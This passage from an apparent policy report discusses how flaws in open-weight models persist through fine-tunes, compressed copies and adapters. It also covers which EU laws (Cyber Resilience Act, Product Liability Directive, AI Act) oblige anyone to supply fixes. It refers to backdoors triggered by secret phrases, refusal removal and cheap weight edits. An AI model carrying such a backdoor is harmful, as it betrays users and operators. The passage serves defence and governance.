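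FLARE-AI forwards flaw reports but does not store them, so downstream users can't use it as a register to look up a model. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws, but have not measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data to future work. These flaws are the hardest to handle in open-weight models, because the developer who receives the report controls only one of many versions.

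### Copies, compressed versions and derivatives

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) mapped the family trees of about 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found sprawling lines of descent, in which one fine-tuned model becomes the base for the next. Using Hugging Face data from July 2025, *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) counted 3.02 million recorded links between parent and child models. The child models include fine-tuned versions, adapters, compressed copies and merges, which combine the weights of several models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7 per cent of downloads were of models at least two steps removed from the original.

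How a fix reaches these versions depends on how each was made:

- Software that loads a model from Hugging Face by name normally fetches the newest files on that page. An author who replaces them therefore reaches users who load the model this way. Careful users fix the exact version instead, because an attacker who took over the page could use the same route.
- A copy on somebody's own disk, or on another site, stays as it was until its owner replaces it.
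- Somebody has to compress the repaired model again and test the result, because rounding can undo the repair, as it did with Perplexity's.
- An adapter works with the repaired base only if the two still fit together. Its maker trained it on the old weights, so the combination needs new tests.
- The maker of a fine-tuned model can repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired base, and usually still has the examples. If the maker has lost interest, the people who use that version are stuck.

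A shortcut for fixing fine-tuned models would be to add the repair's weight changes to them directly. If the repair raises a weight from 0.42 to 0.47 in the original model, and the same weight is 0.40 in a fine-tuned version, adding the difference gives 0.45. But the fine-tuned model may use that weight differently, so the change may fix the flaw, leave it in place or damage something else. Small edits to a single model already have side effects, which gives little reason for confidence in this shortcut.

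Even an easily fixed flaw can persist in models derived from the flawed one. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged, mostly for unsafe file formats or malicious structures rather than poisoned weights. They found 3,757 of these models in the code of public GitHub projects. One, a small text classifier called distilbert-student, had more than 655,000 downloads, although its file could run code as soon as a user opened it. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 more models, only four of which had moved to a safer format. Across the whole set, 419 models descended from a flagged one, and the database had flagged 43 of those too.

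A project that mentions a model in its code may not run it, and the most frequently mentioned model exists only for software tests. But Nguyen and colleagues found no sign, in any of the recurring code patterns, that developers checked where a model came from. The warning stays on the original model's page. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reports that model descriptions tend to get shorter and more formulaic from one generation to the next, so the pages of models derived from the original are unlikely to repeat the warning.

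CVE would not solve this as it stands. Products that share vulnerable code must share one CVE number, but if the organisation assigning the number is unsure whether they share the code, each product should get its own. Fine-tuning may change nearly every weight slightly, and it sometimes removes a backdoor and sometimes leaves it intact, so somebody would have to test each descendant. According to the CVE Board, the CVE record format also lacked fields for tracing a flaw from a component to the products built on it. In January 2026 the board discussed a pilot that would let the makers of such products state whether an upstream flaw affects their products. The meeting's minutes, CVE Board (2026), do not mention models, but the same mechanism could let the maker of a fine-tuned version report that it had tested for a backdoor.

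A model's author can't recall an old release as a car maker recalls cars from registered owners, or replace it remotely as a phone maker updates phones. Downloaded weights can run without an internet connection, and the author can't disable them and usually doesn't know who has them. Some authors require contact details before download, so they can notify those users, but they can't reach people who got a copy elsewhere, which an open licence allows. Deleting the original page would mostly make the repaired version harder to find.

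### Who must supply a fix under EU law

Registers and reporting forms don't oblige anyone to repair a model, but three EU laws come closer to doing so. The table and paragraphs below are based on the texts the EU adopted in 2024 and the guidelines on general-purpose AI models that the European Commission published in July 2025.

| Law | Dates | What it requires about flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting from 11 September 2026, main duties from 11 December 2027 | Manufacturers must repair flaws in their products and report exploited ones |
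| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers must compensate people for harm from defects, including harm from missing security updates |
| AI Act | General-purpose models from 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement a year later | Model providers must document their models, and those with the most powerful models must also reduce risks |

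In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act, mainly to delay its rules for high-risk systems. The duties for general-purpose models were already in force.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act imposes the most direct duty to supply a fix. A manufacturer of software or hardware must deal with flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and security updates must normally be free. The duty extends to components made by others. Suppose a company sells a home automation system built on an open-weight model, and researchers find a backdoor in the weights that is triggered by a secret phrase. The company must inform the model's maintainer and remedy the flaw in its own product, even if it has never seen the training data. If it develops a fix for the model, it must share the relevant code or documentation with the maintainer.

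Since September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, including in products already on sale. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack, a fuller one within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. They must also tell affected users. These duties apply when an attacker breaks into somebody else's system, but not when a person removes the refusals from a model on their own computer, because exploitation counts only if it happens without the system owner's permission.

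Manufacturers must, where technically feasible, deliver security updates separately from new features. For ordinary software, this lets cautious customers install only the fix. Separating the two is hard for AI models, because full retraining changes the whole model at once and even a small weight patch can alter unrelated answers. A policy patch or a filter comes closest to meeting the requirement.

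It is unclear whether the Act covers weights on their own. It defines software as the part of an information system that consists of computer code. A publisher could argue that a model file is not code because it consists of numbers that do nothing until a program uses them. A critic could reply that any compiled program is also a file of numbers, and that the weights determine what the system does. A company that sells a finished application with a model inside cannot use the publisher's argument.

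The exemption for open source depends on what counts as a model's source code, the question Debian debated. Free and open-source software that its maker does not monetise is outside the main duties, and the definition requires the maker to share the source code openly. A freely licensed open-weight model could qualify if the weights are the source code, as Hartman thought. Most open-weight models would not qualify if it is the training data, as Zhou thought, and their publishers could owe users more. Models whose licences restrict how people use them should fail the definition on either view. Whether a company monetises weights by giving them away to attract customers to its paid services is also debatable.

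The Act has lighter rules for "stewards", such as foundations that support open-source software intended for commercial use. They must have a security policy and report exploited flaws in software they help develop, but they face no fines. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market takes on a manufacturer's duties for the affected part, or for the whole product if the change affects its overall security. A business that sells a fine-tuned version of someone else's model could therefore take on these duties, if the model counts as a product.

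### The Product Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive can make manufacturers liable for defects caused by missing security updates, although its recitals state that it does not require anyone to issue updates. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. That defence is unavailable if the defect comes from missing security updates that were within the manufacturer's control.

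If a stranger uses the hidden command to turn off the heating in winter and the pipes burst, the owner can claim from the maker of the home automation system, and the stranger's part in the damage does not reduce the maker's liability. The maker would have a much better defence if it had supplied a repaired model and the owner had not installed it. A court can also order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which might include records of how the company trained or tested the model.

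Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for injury, damage to property that is not solely for professional use, and the loss or corruption of private data. A company whose passwords leaked through a backdoor like ProjectDiscovery's would have to rely on a contract or other law.

The Directive expressly treats software as a product, and its recitals include AI systems. A component can be intangible, so weights inside a finished product are covered. Bare weights are a harder case because the recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book or the mere source code of a program. Weights resemble software if they are compared to a binary, but might fall outside the Directive if they are compared to source code. Open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. If a company builds it into a product, the company is liable for the resulting defect, not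 the volunteer who wrote the software.

### The AI Act and people who modify models

The AI Act covers bare weights most clearly, because it regulates general-purpose AI models separately from the systems built on them, but it has the least to do with supplying fixes. Providers must document how they trained a model, help companies that build on it understand it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release the weights under a free and open-source licence can skip most of the documentation, but not the summary. Like the Open Source Initiative's data information, the summary won't identify particular poisoned documents.

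Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office. The law presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and openly licensed models are not exempt. The Commission can ask any provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. This is practical when the model runs on the provider's own computers, but a provider that has published the weights could do little more than take down the download page.

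Whether a downstream user who modifies a model becomes a provider depends mainly on how much computing power the modification uses. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original, which for the larger Olmo 3 model would be about 19 days on the machines that trained it. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. A new provider's duties cover only the modification, including any new training data.

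Nearly all the repairs and attacks on finished models described so far use far less computing power than that threshold. Neither Perplexity nor ProjectDiscovery, for example, would become the provider of a model under the guidelines, although a company that sells an AI system under its own name can have separate duties for that system. Computing power is a reasonable measure of how much of a model is new, but a poor measure of how dangerous a change is, because an attacker can rewrite seven neurons with almost none.
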